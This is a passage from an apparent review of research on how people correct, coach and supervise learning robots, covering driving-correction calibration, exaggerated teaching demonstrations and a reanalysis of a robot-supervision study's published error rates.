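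In the first experiment, 27 people labelled the calibration tasks four times. One group received helpful advice, another received deliberately bad advice, and a third received none. The advice covered only how far to turn the wheel. People given helpful advice moved 0.33 closer to the ideal on the vector scale. Those given bad advice moved 0.30 further away, and those given none changed by only 0.01. Practice alone is unlikely to have made people worse, so the bad advice probably caused the decline.

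Advice that helped people judge how far to turn the wheel made their timing significantly worse, while bad advice about how far to turn made their timing better. A robot therefore can't simply fix over-correction and lateness one after the other, as if they were separate habits.

The second experiment tested whether advice on both errors at once would overload people. Thirty-nine people labelled the calibration tasks five times and received advice on both errors, only their worse one, or neither. In the third experiment, 60 people trained cars on three new routes, and half received advice on both errors. The table gives the average change in each group, and a positive number means people moved closer to the ideal.

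| Group | How far they turned the wheel | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, advice on both errors | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Second experiment, advice on the worse error | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Second experiment, no advice | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Third experiment, advice on both errors | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Third experiment, no advice | 0.004 | −0.05 |

In the second experiment, people given advice on both errors improved significantly more overall than people given no advice, but not significantly more than people given advice on the worse error alone. The groups didn't differ significantly on either kind of error measured separately. In the third experiment, advice significantly improved how far people turned the wheel, but not their timing. Timing may be harder to change by instruction because it depends partly on how quickly a person can react to the car.

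The advice also helped the learner. On the third new route, the cars of advised people ended closer to the goal, a difference that was barely significant (p = 0.045). People who had received advice also reported a lower workload, averaging 44 compared with 51 for the others.

None of the three experiments included a group whose members all received the same general advice regardless of their errors, so they show that advice can improve people's labels, but not that it needs to be personal. If most people in a group over-correct, telling everyone to turn the wheel less might work almost as well.

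### Consistent errors don't average out

Laskey and colleagues represent labelling error as random noise that averages to zero, which more data can overcome. In one of their simulations, a robot received a random label 30 percent of the time and still learned to perform as well as its supervisor, although it needed more examples.

Averaging doesn't remove a personal style. Suppose that at a certain bend, a person's labels vary randomly with a standard deviation of 30 degrees and are also 34 degrees too large on average. Averaging 100 independent labels reduces the random error to about 3 degrees (30/√100), but the 34-degree error remains however many labels the person supplies. Checking the average error over a whole drive could miss the problem, because turning too far left cancels out turning too far right.

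Pooling data from many people can hide it as well. If another person under-corrects by 32 degrees at the same bend, the average of the two is only 1 degree off. A car that learns from both may steer well, even though it would steer badly if it learned from either one alone. Timing errors cancel less completely. Averaging an early turn with a late one gives a turn that starts early, ends late and is too shallow in between. Treating error as noise may therefore be reasonable for a robot with many teachers, but riskier for a household robot that learns from one owner.

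The Boltzmann-rational model has a similar weakness, because its reliability number, β, doesn't represent which way a person errs. Fitting a separate β to each person would make the robot learn less from someone who is always a second late. MIND MELD can learn more from the same person by shifting their labels back in time.

This advantage depends on the errors staying consistent. The groups without advice provide some evidence that they do, since their average distance from the ideal barely changed over four or five rounds. But an average can hide individual changes, and each experiment was short. Schrum and colleagues expect people's styles to change over longer periods. A few sentences of advice can also change a style, as the coaching experiments show, and would make a vector from the original calibration out of date.

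Reciprocal MIND MELD deals with this by using another network to update the vector from a person's latest labels, without repeating the calibration. The updated vectors correlated only weakly (0.23) with how well the car then drove. This network also had to learn from the first two experiments, in which the researchers knew the right answers.

### The need for right answers

Calibration requires tasks for which someone can calculate the right answer, at least approximately. When Schrum shifted the answers away from the optimum, MIND MELD's advantage over DAgger shrank but persisted up to a shift of 15 percent. But a planner can calculate steering angles in a simulator much more easily than the right way to tidy a kitchen.

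Hedlund-Botti suggests calibrating a household robot on simple tasks, such as picking up and pushing a block, before using the person's vector for housework. That would work only if people make the same kinds of errors in the simple tasks and in housework. Schrum also proposes translating a vector from one robot to another, for example from a car to a robot arm. The driving experiments tested neither idea, because their final tasks used the same simulator and steering wheel as the calibration.

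The right steering may also differ from person to person. MIND MELD's calibration defines it as the steering that follows the shortest safe path to the ball, but Schrum and colleagues acknowledged in the pilot paper that some drivers might prefer a scenic route. Similarly, someone who likes to keep well clear of obstacles would look like an over-corrector, and the algorithm would remove part of the steering they wanted. It would do the same to someone who over-corrected deliberately to make a point.

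In the main study, the MIND MELD car took significantly more direct routes than the DAgger car, although the researchers had never asked participants to teach it the shortest one. Schrum thinks participants probably wanted a short route and over-corrected by accident, but calls this speculative. The steering data alone can't show whether this is right, because a person who turns too far by mistake may supply the same labels as one who wants a wider turn. Schrum suggests that the robot could ask people what they intended, then correct their errors while leaving their preferences alone.

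## Exaggerating in order to teach

Someone may also turn the wheel too far on purpose because they think a stronger signal will teach the car faster. This contradicts the assumption that corrections are literal. The clearest experiments on how teaching changes people's behaviour used demonstrations, so they are only indirect evidence about corrections.

### Showing and doing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compared people who did a task to people who showed someone else how to do it. In their first experiment, 60 people recruited online moved around a grid with three possible goals. The doing group read "The reward is at location X" and earned a bonus for reaching it. The showing group read "Show your partner that the reward is at location X" and earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

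The two groups chose different paths, even though any path that ended at the goal revealed its location. To reach a goal in the upper right, a person could go right first or up first. Going up first made the destination clearer, because going right first was also a sensible way to reach another goal in the lower right. The showing group took the clearer kind of path 1.82 times per goal on average, compared with 1.05 for the doing group.

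Ho and colleagues explain this with a model in three steps:

1. A person who is doing the task chooses actions according to the Boltzmann-rational model.
2. An observer who assumes this works backwards from the path to the probability of each objective.
3. A person who is showing the task prefers paths that would make the observer confident in the right objective.

In an example from Milli and Dragan, a robot watches someone walk and tries to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. Suppose people who are not trying to teach the robot walk on the grass half the time if it is allowed, and always use the pavement if it isn't. If the robot initially considers both possibilities equally likely and sees someone on the pavement, it should put the probability that grass is allowed at one third. If it sees someone on the grass, it can be certain that grass is allowed. A person who wants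 to show this will therefore walk on the grass, even if the pavement is just as quick.

The second experiment by Ho and colleagues produced the coloured-tile data that Milli and Dragan later analysed. Participants crossed a grid of white and coloured tiles to reach a goal. White was always safe, but orange, purple and cyan could each be safe or lose the participant 2 points. All participants knew which colours were safe. The showing group also knew that someone else would watch their path and then cross a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points on top of their own.

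People doing the task took efficient routes, while people showing it visited a wider variety of safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and walked back and forth where two safe colours met. The showing group returned to earlier tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the doing group. The two groups scored about the same.

Careless play could also produce detours, so Ho and colleagues fitted a model of doing and a model of showing to each group. The model of doing can represent carelessness through a noise setting, but the model of showing still fit the showing group better. Researchers would need a similar comparison to tell exaggerated corrections from clumsy ones.

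Ho and colleagues also gave the paths to a standard learning algorithm that assumes people are simply doing the task. The algorithm inferred the value of the tiles more accurately from the showing group's paths. The researchers show this improvement in a chart but don't give a number for it.

People may exaggerate less when they correct a robot arm, because pushing it further takes effort, whereas extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty. The detours also gave the learner accurate information, since every extra coloured tile really was safe, but an exaggerated push misleads a literal learner about how far to move. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that exaggeration in a demonstration takes on special meaning because the person and the observer both understand that the person is trying to communicate. The one-line rule does not include this shared understanding.

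### Adapting to the learner

In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014) studied how a learner's mistakes affect the teacher's next demonstration. They asked 59 people with no experience of robots to teach a humanoid robot eight everyday actions, such as cleaning a window with a sponge. After each demonstration, the robot either copied the whole movement or just moved the object straight to its final position. The person could then demonstrate the action again.

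On average, people gave 2.64 demonstrations when the robot copied only the final position and 1.56 when it copied the movement. When the robot's first attempt was partly right, they emphasised the important parts of the action in their second demonstration. When it was wrong, they simplified the demonstration, so a learner's mistake doesn't always lead people to exaggerate. The robot copied each action the same way every time, so the experiment doesn't show how people's teaching would have changed if the robot had improved.

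In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether a learner's skill affects the feedback people give. People recruited online trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing green squares. The researchers told them that the dog was already bad, alright or good at this, and programmed its first two walks to match. On the third walk, every dog took the same route, which was safe but not the shortest. Participants rated each step from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise) rather than correcting the dog.

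People gave the first step of the third walk an average rating of 9.8 when the dog had previously been bad, −18.3 when it had been alright and −10.8 when it had been good. The last two ratings did not differ significantly. People tended to praise the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and to punish the same step when it didn't.

MacGlashan and colleagues represent such feedback as an advantage, the value of an action minus the value of what the learner would usually do. If a step has a value of 6, its advantage is +2 for a learner whose usual behaviour is worth 4, and −2 for one whose usual behaviour is worth 8. Trainers who give feedback this way can praise an imperfect step early on and punish it later. They can also stop praising a good action once the learner has adopted it.

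The researchers built an algorithm called COACH to learn from ratings of this kind. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found that COACH can perform poorly with three types of feedback, including advantages. They proved that a modified version converges with all three.

If people correct robots the way they rated the dog, the size of a correction will depend on the robot's current skill as well as the objective. Someone might push an unskilled robot only part of the way as a first step, or push hard at first and more gently later. An algorithm that assumed a fixed amount of exaggeration would misinterpret both. The dog experiment doesn't show whether people do either, because participants could only give ratings.

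People can adapt only to what they know about the learner. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* that a robot's behaviour after corrections shows people some of what it has learned. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) tested a more direct signal in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*. In an online study, 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort objects into bins. In some versions, the learner moved towards the bin it expected before the object went into the correct one. The researchers found that this feedback could change which examples people chose and make the learner more accurate. In a second study, a real robot looked towards the bin it expected. The benefits were greater when people knew what the robot's gaze meant, because otherwise some took it for a simple acknowledgement.

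### Looking for exaggeration in corrections

There is little direct evidence that people exaggerate corrections in order to teach. The closest evidence comes from *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024), which reports two experiments, each with 32 people who had no background in robotics. In the first, a computer placed a simulated robot arm in a series of positions, and participants drew an arrow to show the direction and strength of the force the arm should apply. These arrows resemble the steering labels in the driving studies, although participants weren't responding to an action the robot had chosen. The second experiment used a real arm, and the arrows showed how far it should move.

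In the early rounds, participants often drew large arrows pointing at the target. Zhu and colleagues compare this with an earlier finding that people like to teach with extreme examples. But they do not report how common or how excessive these arrows were, and participants may have drawn them only because they did not know how much force the arm needed.

All participants watched the robot act out what it had learned. Those who received no other guidance mostly varied the direction of their arrows, not the size. In simulation, their average error hardly changed over eight rounds. Another group also saw the correct arrow next to their own after each answer, and their error fell by about 69 percent. So even if the large arrows began as a teaching strategy, seeing the robot's behavior did not lead most people to abandon it.

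One participant in the first cup study thought that a hard enough push made the robot switch to the correct behaviour, and so had a reason to push harder than necessary. The robot had no such switch, but a harder push would have moved the arm further and changed the weights more, which may have felt like a switch. Nobody knows whether the participant then pushed harder on purpose.

People may also push too far because the arm resists them. In Pang and colleagues' study, for example, holding the arm 10 centimetres off its path took about 30 newtons. If such an arm learned from the push and moved its planned path 5 centimetres towards the person's target, the same force would take it 15 centimetres off the original path. The person would overshoot, without intending to teach anything, until they noticed and eased off.

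An experiment could separate these explanations by marking the desired path and changing only what people believe about the robot. Half the participants would be told that the robot learns from their corrections, and half that it forgets each one. The robot would behave identically for both groups, so clumsiness and resistance should affect them equally. If people who thought the robot was learning overshot further, the difference would probably come from trying to teach. Changing the arm's stiffness would show how much resistance contributes. The first cup study compared a learning robot with one that never learned, but the two also moved differently, and that could explain the difference in how hard people pushed.

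### Guessing wrong about the person

Suppose a robot arm passes right next to a vase, and a person who wants 10 centimetres of clearance pushes it 20 centimetres away to make the correction clear. A learner that takes corrections literally infers that the person wants 20 centimetres, while one that expects people to double their corrections infers 10. The table compares this person with someone who also wants 10 centimetres but pushes the arm exactly that far.

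| Person | Pushes the arm to | Literal learner concludes | Learner expecting exaggeration concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 10 cm | 10 cm | 5 cm |
| Exaggerates | 20 cm | 20 cm | 10 cm |

Which mistake is more dangerous depends on the task. Here the literal learner's mistake causes a detour, while the other learner's mistake brings the arm too close to the vase. But when someone wants to lower a cup, taking an exaggerated push literally could bring the cup too close to the table.

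The person can also correct the robot again. If a literal person keeps correcting the learner that expects exaggeration, the clearance goes from 5 to 7.5 to 8.75 centimetres, so the person needs extra pushes but the error shrinks each time. If the other person keeps doubling their corrections to the literal learner, the clearance goes from 20 to 0 and back to 20, though a real person would probably notice and push less. Exaggeration can help if the learner is slow, because a learner that moves only halfway towards each corrected path would reach the intended 10 centimetres after one push to 20.

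These examples show a limit to Milli and Dragan's proof that taking people literally is the safer mistake. The proof assumes that someone who tries to teach a literal robot does at least as well as someone who acts literally. That holds when a person exaggerates to a slow learner, but not in the table, where the exaggerated push leaves the literal learner 10 centimetres off and a literal push would have taught it the right distance. Some participants in the arrow experiment didn't adjust the size of their arrows, which suggests that people won't always adapt as the proof requires.

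The grass example shows the strongest reason to be cautious about building robots that expect people to teach. Such a robot assumes that anyone who is allowed on the grass will walk on it to show that it is allowed. If it sees someone on the pavement, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, but it may be wrong if the person just happened to take the pavement. A literal robot would put the probability that grass is forbidden at only two thirds. This is too cautious if the person was teaching, but the robot can still revise its estimate.

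Milli and Dragan also examined why the literal reading did no worse on the coloured-tile data, even for people who were trying to teach. The model of doing was the better fit for 89.7 percent of the people who were only doing the task, but the model of showing was the better fit for just 70 percent of those asked to show it. When the researchers simulated people who taught only 70 percent of the time, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. Even at 90 percent, the robot that expected teaching would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so the participants must also have differed from the model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

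Giving that robot a more accurate model, in which people mix teaching with literal behaviour, did not help either. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict people's behaviour better and still be worse for inferring what they want. Their numbers can be applied to nine pushes:

- Three come from people who want a little clearance. Two are small and one is medium.
- Six come from people who want a lot of clearance. Two are medium and four are large.

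An accurate model predicts that people in each group make a medium push a third of the time. If the robot assumes that the two groups are equally common, it can't infer from a medium push which group the person belongs to. A less accurate model raises the prediction to two thirds for people who want a lot of clearance. The robot then infers two-to-one odds that a medium push came from someone in that group, and two of the three medium pushes did. The less accurate model works better because its error offsets the robot's false assumption that the groups are the same size.

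Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of giving them more elaborate models of teaching. The arrow experiments partly support this. In simulation, after the guidance stopped, people who had seen the correct arrows still had about 51 percent less error than at the start, and about 50 percent less on a skill they hadn't practised with guidance. Similarly, the arm near the vase might display the clearance it has inferred. A person who wanted 10 centimetres and saw 20 would know they had pushed too far.

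## Supervising a pick-and-place robot: missed and unnecessary corrections

A missed correction leaves no trace in the data, unlike an exaggerated push. To find missed corrections, researchers have to know whether the robot would have succeeded if left alone. In their 2025 study at Yale University, Wang and colleagues therefore planned every success and failure in advance. They wanted to test three assumptions they had identified in earlier work, about when people correct a robot, how well they judge whether it needs correcting and how they weigh effort.

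Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a block into a hole. Without help, the robot would succeed in 75 percent of attempts for half of the people (16 failures each) and in 25 percent for the other half (48 failures each).

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes the set-up in more detail. The blocks came in four shapes, and each shape had four holes of different colours. In a failing trial, the arm might head for a spot slightly off target or for a hole of the wrong colour. Participants could take hold of the arm and move it at any time. When they let go, the robot kept its hand at the angle they had left it and planned a new path to the nearest position that would work.

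The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that their bonus would depend on how many placements succeeded. In fact, everyone received the full bonus, and the robot learned nothing. Because its skill stayed constant, the researchers could compare early trials with late ones. But people with the weak robot corrected it about 47 times each without seeing it improve, which could have discouraged them.

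The robot also moved in one of three ways. Predictable motion took an efficient path to the goal. Legible motion revealed the goal early, for instance by swinging out to the left when the correct hole was the left of two. Illegible motion made the goal hard to guess. The two levels of skill and three kinds of motion made six conditions, with ten people in each.

### What trust should do

Wang and colleagues expected people to correct a robot less if they trusted it more. They predicted that people would miss more failures by the strong robot and give more unnecessary corrections to the weak one.

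A sensible supervisor would also do this when a motion is hard to judge. Suppose a certain wobble of the arm is twice as common in successes as in failures. The weak robot fails three times as often as it succeeds, so after a wobble the odds of failure are 3 to 2, or 60 percent. For the strong robot, which fails a third as often as it succeeds, they are 1 to 6, or about 14 percent. Someone who steps in whenever failure is more likely than success would correct the weak robot after a wobble but not the strong one.

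An earlier study, *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), similarly found that participants became less likely to intervene as their trust in the robot grew.

Wang and colleagues reported the opposite. According to their paper, people withheld more of the necessary corrections from the weak robot and gave more unnecessary ones to the strong robot. These are the average rates they published, with each measure as they define it:

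| Measure | Weak robot | Strong robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failing trials that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successful trials that people corrected | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Uncorrected trials that were failures | 4.1% | 7.1% |

The last row matters most for an algorithm that learns from silence, because it gives the chance that silence is misleading. Based on it, the researchers advise treating silence as a less reliable endorsement when the robot is highly competent.

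### The published rates don't fit together

The values in the table's third row are very different from those calculated from the first two. A person with the weak robot faced 48 failures and would have missed 11.3 percent of them, or about 5.4. They would have left alone 98 percent of the 16 successes, or about 15.7. So about 26 percent of the uncorrected trials would have been failures, but the table gives 4.1 percent. The same calculation for the strong robot gives about 1 percent, compared with 7.1 percent in the table. The rates are averages over people, which can shift these figures somewhat but could hardly reverse the order of the two robots.

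The most likely explanation is that the researchers mixed up the denominators. The figures published as the share of failures that people missed seem to be the share of uncorrected trials that were failures, and vice versa. The figures published as the share of successes that people corrected seem to be the share of corrected trials that would have succeeded.

The best evidence for this is that people can only miss a whole number of failures. The 30 people with the weak robot faced 30 × 48 = 1,440 failures in total. The published miss rate of 0.1127 would mean 162.3 missed failures, and neither 162 nor 163 gives that rate to four decimal places. The rate in the last row, 0.0410, matches 59 missed failures out of 1,440. For the strong robot, 0.0281 doesn't match any whole number out of 480 failures, but 0.0708 matches 34. Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis without the first 16 trials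 and without the first 32. In both cases, the figures labelled as misses fail the same check for both robots, and the figures from the other measure pass it.

The number of corrections supports the same conclusion. The researchers' appendix lists 1,411 corrections of the weak robot and 539 of the strong one, counting only the first correction in each trial. The published rates would imply about 1,287 and 608. If the labels are the wrong way round, the counts can be worked out exactly:

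| Recalculated from the appendix | Weak robot | Strong robot |
|---|---|---|
| Missed corrections, out of all failures | 59 of 1,440 (4.1%) | 34 of 480 (7.1%) |
| Unnecessary corrections, out of all successes | 30 of 480 (6.3%) | 93 of 1,440 (6.5%) |
| Failures, out of all uncorrected trials | 59 of 509 (11.6%) | 34 of 1,381 (2.5%) |
| Successes, out of all corrected trials | 30 of 1,411 (2.1%) | 93 of 539 (17.3%) |

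Three of the four figures in the last two rows are close to the published 11.3, 2.8 and 2.0 percent, but the fourth is 17.3 percent, compared with 9.8 in the paper. Averaging each person's share of unnecessary corrections, instead of pooling everyone's corrections, can explain the gap if a few participants made most of the unnecessary ones. For example, if one person corrected all 64 trials, 75 percent of their corrections would be unnecessary. If nine others corrected only the 16 failures, the average of the ten shares would be 7.5 percent, although 23 percent of the group's corrections were unnecessary. The published figures do vary widely between people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

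Wang and colleagues tested a fourth measure, labelled as the share of corrected trials that would have succeeded, and found that the robot's skill had no significant effect on it. The measure may have been mislabelled. Those shares were 2 and 17 percent, so the lack of a significant effect would be surprising. It would not be surprising if the measure was the rate of unnecessary corrections, which was 6.3 and 6.5 percent.

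Only a recount of the original trial records could establish the correct figures. Until someone publishes one, the recalculated figures are a better guide than the published ones, which are arithmetically impossible for the design the paper describes.

### What remains of the reversal

The corrected figures remove the paper's most surprising results. People missed a larger share of failures with the strong robot, as the trust hypothesis predicted, and they gave unnecessary corrections to both robots at almost the same rate.

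The published pattern can arise solely because the weak robot fails more often, even if people treat the two robots identically. Suppose someone misses 5 percent of failures and needlessly corrects 6 percent of successes with either robot. With the weak robot, they leave 2.4 failures and 15 successes uncorrected, so 14 percent of their uncorrected trials are failures. With the strong robot, they leave 0.8 failures and 45 successes uncorrected, so the share is under 2 percent.

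Wang and colleagues summarised the study again in 2026, after enlarging the dataset to 120 people and 7,435 trials. They wrote that people tend to step in earlier, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seems more competent. They did not mention missed corrections.

One piece of Wang and colleagues' original advice now looks doubtful. They suggested that designers consider having a highly competent robot make occasional harmless mistakes on purpose, so that people would stop correcting it needlessly. But people corrected only 6.5 percent of the strong robot's successes, and the rate was no lower for the weak robot, which made many mistakes. Deliberate mistakes might even prompt more interventions. In one plan from the 2018 trust study, the robot fails on purpose with some bottles before it reaches for a glass cup, to lower the person's trust and make them more likely to step in and save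 the glass.

In Pang and colleagues' study, people may have pushed correct motions because they expected errors. The Yale participants with the weak robot also saw failures in three trials out of four, yet they left about 94 percent of the successes alone, so expecting errors isn't enough to make people push everything. The Yale participants may have been more selective because they could wait until the end of a motion and still save the placement.

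### Misses became rarer with practice

Wang and colleagues had a different explanation for the misses they thought they had found. They suggested that people give an incompetent robot the "benefit of the doubt" and wait until it is clearly about to fail, but expect more of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble.

The recalculated miss rate is lower with the weak robot. If people had let some failures go to save effort, the rate would have been higher, because the weak robot needed three times as many corrections. The other explanation also implies a higher rate.

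The order of the trials also tells against tiredness. Wang and colleagues found significantly more missed corrections in the first half of the session than in the second (p = 0.0095). That test probably used the mislabelled measure, but the true miss rate fell too. It can be reconstructed from the analyses that left out early trials, assuming that every run of 16 trials had the same mix of successes and failures:

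| Trials | Failures missed with the weak robot | Failures missed with the strong robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 26 of 360 (7.2%) | 20 of 120 (16.7%) |
| 17 to 32 | 11 of 360 (3.1%) | 8 of 120 (6.7%) |
| 33 to 64 | 22 of 720 (3.1%) | 6 of 240 (2.5%) |

Misses fell by more than half. If people had grown tired or discouraged, misses should have become more common, especially with the weak robot. But the session lasted only about an hour, so the result is only weak evidence about a full working day.

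The table also weakens the idea that people miss failures because they have come to trust a robot. If that were the reason, the difference between the robots should grow as people watch the robot succeed. Instead, it was largest at the start, when they had little reason to trust it. The difference was significant over all 64 trials (p = 0.022) but far from significant without the first eight (p = 0.51).

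Practice at recognising failures fits the results better. A block that will land slightly off target looks much like one that will fit, and people may need to see a few failures before they can tell the difference. People with the weak robot saw 12 failures in their first 16 trials, while people with the strong robot did not see their twelfth until trial 48. Over each person's first 12 failures, the weak-robot group missed 26 and the strong-robot group missed between 28 and 34. Comparing people who have seen the same number of failures removes most of the apparent effect of the robot's competence.

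Supervisors of a robot that rarely fails get little practice at spotting failures, so they may keep missing them for longer. Showing them a few typical failures before the work begins might help, though the Yale study did not test this.

### Earlier corrections of the strong robot

The denominator mix-up doesn't affect the study's results on timing. People corrected the strong robot earlier than the weak one when its motion was predictable or legible. When the motion was illegible, the timing didn't differ significantly between the two robots.

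| Average at the first correction | Weak robot | Strong robot |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the start, predictable motion | 14.3 s | 13.5 s |
| Time since the start, legible motion | 14.8 s | 13.6 s |
| Path still to travel, predictable motion | 5% | 14% |
| Path still to travel, legible motion | 4% | 16% |

Wang and colleagues also estimated how wrong the robot looked when people stepped in. At each moment they calculated the probability of each goal given the robot's motion so far. They then measured how far these probabilities were from the correct goal using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match. For legible motion, the divergence averaged 0.0047 when people corrected the strong robot and 0.0075 when they corrected the weak one. The figures for predictable motion were similar. The researchers conclude that people tolerate less deviation from a robot that usually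 does well.

If so, this contradicts the assumption of a fixed acceptance threshold, because people would correct a fault in one robot but not the same fault in the other. It would also support the benefit-of-the-doubt explanation, at least for when people step in. Similarly, in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), an experienced supervisor described giving an exploring robot time before taking over.

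But these averages include unnecessary corrections, which made up about 17 percent of the strong robot's corrections and only 2 percent of the weak robot's. People may have corrected real failures at the same point with both robots, when about 4.5 percent of the path remained. The strong robot's average would still rise to 15 percent if the unnecessary corrections came with about 65 percent of the path left. A few people who habitually grabbed the arm early could have raised the average this much. The data are compatible with this explanation, since the standard deviations for the strong robot (18 and 23 percentage points) are larger than the averages.

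The mix of corrections could also explain part of the difference in how wrong the robot looked. If 17 percent of corrections had a divergence of zero and the rest averaged 0.0075, the overall average would be about 0.0062, which accounts for a little under half of the drop from 0.0075 to 0.0047. Some real difference in tolerance may remain, but comparing only the corrections of failing trials would be a fairer test.

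The p-values for timing are also too small. Wang and colleagues treated all 1,950 corrections as independent, although each person made about 32 of them. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the test results. If a fifth of the variation in timing came from lasting differences between people, the 1,950 corrections would carry about as much information as 270 independent ones. The tests of missed and unnecessary corrections don't have this problem because they used one rate per person.

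Most people waited until late to correct either robot. Waiting had little downside, because they only had to move the arm before it released the block, and waiting gave them more time to see where the arm was going.

### How much silence tells a learner

Wang and colleagues argue that a missed correction harms learning more than an unnecessary one, because an unnecessary correction still shows a correct way to do the task. This holds for a learner that copies corrections, but not for Luo and colleagues' method, which penalises the step just before any intervention. If that method were trained on the strong robot's data, about one correction in six would penalise a motion that was going to succeed.

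How much a learner should trust silence depends on both the person and the robot:

odds of success after silence = odds of success before × (chance of silence if the trial will succeed ÷ chance of silence if it will fail)

With the weak robot, people stayed silent in 93.8 percent of successes and 4.1 percent of failures. Silence therefore multiplied the odds of success by about 23, from 1:3 to about 7.6:1, or an 88 percent chance. With the strong robot, people stayed silent in 93.5 percent of successes and 7.1 percent of failures. Silence multiplied the odds by only 13, but the starting odds were higher, so they rose from 3:1 to about 40:1, or a 97.5 percent chance.

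The advice to rely less on silence with a competent robot is therefore only partly right. Silence was slightly weaker evidence of success with the strong robot, because people missed more of its failures. But an uncorrected trial was much more likely to be a success with the strong robot than with the weak one, because most of the strong robot's trials were successes anyway. An algorithm that labels every uncorrected trial as good would be wrong about one time in nine with the weak robot and one time in forty with the strong one.

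A robot that really learns would start out more like the weak robot and become more like the strong one. Early in training, when it fails often, missed failures would make up the largest share of its uncorrected behaviour. An algorithm could therefore give uncorrected behaviour less weight at first and more later, if it can estimate how often the robot currently fails. The rate of corrections gives a rough estimate. In the Yale data, people corrected 73 percent of the weak robot's trials and 28 percent of the strong robot's, close to the true failure rates of 75 and 25 percent.

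These figures come from favourable conditions. Participants had one robot to watch and nothing else to do, each trial ended in a clear success or failure, and they expected to be paid for successes. People who supervise a household robot while cooking would probably miss more errors.

### Do people trade precision against effort?

The standard model's effort penalty implies that people stop improving a correction when more precision is no longer worth the effort. Wang and colleagues tested this by correlating precision with effort. They measured precision by how close the robot's hand was to the correct position and angle at the end of the first correction, and effort by adding up the torque the person applied over time.

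The correlation was positive in all six conditions but always weak. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1:

| Motion | Weak robot | Strong robot |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Illegible | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legible | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Wang and colleagues take this as empirical support for the assumed trade-off, but only the correlations of 0.18 and 0.17 are larger than chance would easily produce with this many corrections, even if every correction is treated as independent. With a correlation of 0.18, the ranking by effort accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in the ranking by precision.

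They also report that, for the weak robot, the correlation was significantly lower with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.0075), and they suggest relying less on the trade-off in that condition. This was the only significant difference among the eleven comparisons they list. They say they corrected for multiple testing with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, but if they had applied it to all eleven comparisons, the only significant result would have needed a p-value below about 0.0045.

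Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that people were trading effort against precision. Careful people may push for longer and also place the block better, so effort and precision would rise together across the group even if nobody had weighed one against the other. People can also make the trade-off without producing a correlation. Someone might move the arm 5 centimetres when it is slightly off target and 40 centimetres when it is heading for the wrong hole, and stop 1 centimetre from the right position both times. They may have decided each time that the last centimetre wasn't worth the effort, as the model assumes. But their effort varies greatly while their precision stays the same, so the correlation is zero.

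People had little reason to be precise about position, because once they let go, the robot planned its own way to the nearest workable goal. The angle of the hand mattered more, because the robot kept it. The precision score weighted position and angle equally, so it included some errors that didn't affect whether the block went in.

The effort score also has a weakness. Wang and colleagues define it by adding up the torque over time and then taking the size of the total, so a push to the left followed by an equal push to the right would count as no effort. The score could therefore miss much of the work people do when they nudge the arm back and forth to line up a block precisely.

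The researchers could test directly whether people weigh precision against effort by making the arm stiffer in half of the trials and keeping everything else the same, including the starting errors. If people do make this trade-off, they should stop further from the target when the arm is harder to move, and come closer again if the bonus depends on accuracy.

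## What prompts people to step in

An algorithm that models people as having an acceptance threshold must also specify what they apply it to. They might judge the robot's next action, the efficiency of its path, or its progress in the last few seconds. Two sets of real corrections help distinguish these possibilities. One is the enlarged Yale pick-and-place dataset, and the other comes from the University of Washington, where eight people supervised simulated robots that were still learning.

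### Judging the next action

Korkmaz and Bıyık built MILE around a person who compares what they would do next with what they expect the robot to do next. The person has to decide before seeing the robot's action, so the comparison relies on their mental picture of the robot. The model gives the probability that they step in:

P(step in) = Φ( value of the person's own action − expected value of the robot's action − c )

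Here c is the burden of stepping in, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50 percent and 1 into 84 percent.

Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. Suppose the person's own action is worth 5, the person expects the robot's action to be worth 3, and c is 1. Subtracting 3 and c from 5 leaves 1, which gives an 84 percent probability that the person steps in. If the jar is plastic, a fall does less harm, so the robot's action might be worth 4.5, and the probability drops to 31 percent. If the jar is glass but the controller is awkward and c rises to 3, the probability is 16 percent.

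The researchers chose c by hand for each task, so it doesn't measure how burdensome people find stepping in. For a task with a real robot arm, they set c to 70 and divided the result by 100 before applying Φ. With these settings, the model gives a 24 percent chance of stepping in even when the person expects the robot to do as well as they would themselves.

Ten people aged 20 to 28 tested the model on that task, in which the arm had to put an eight-sided block through the matching hole in a box. They first watched three of the robot's attempts to learn what it could do, then supervised it and could take control at any time. In one part of the study, the robot retrained after every two attempts, for five rounds. MILE predicted interventions better than a rule that always predicts no intervention, and better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds. The paper shows the scores only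 in a chart.

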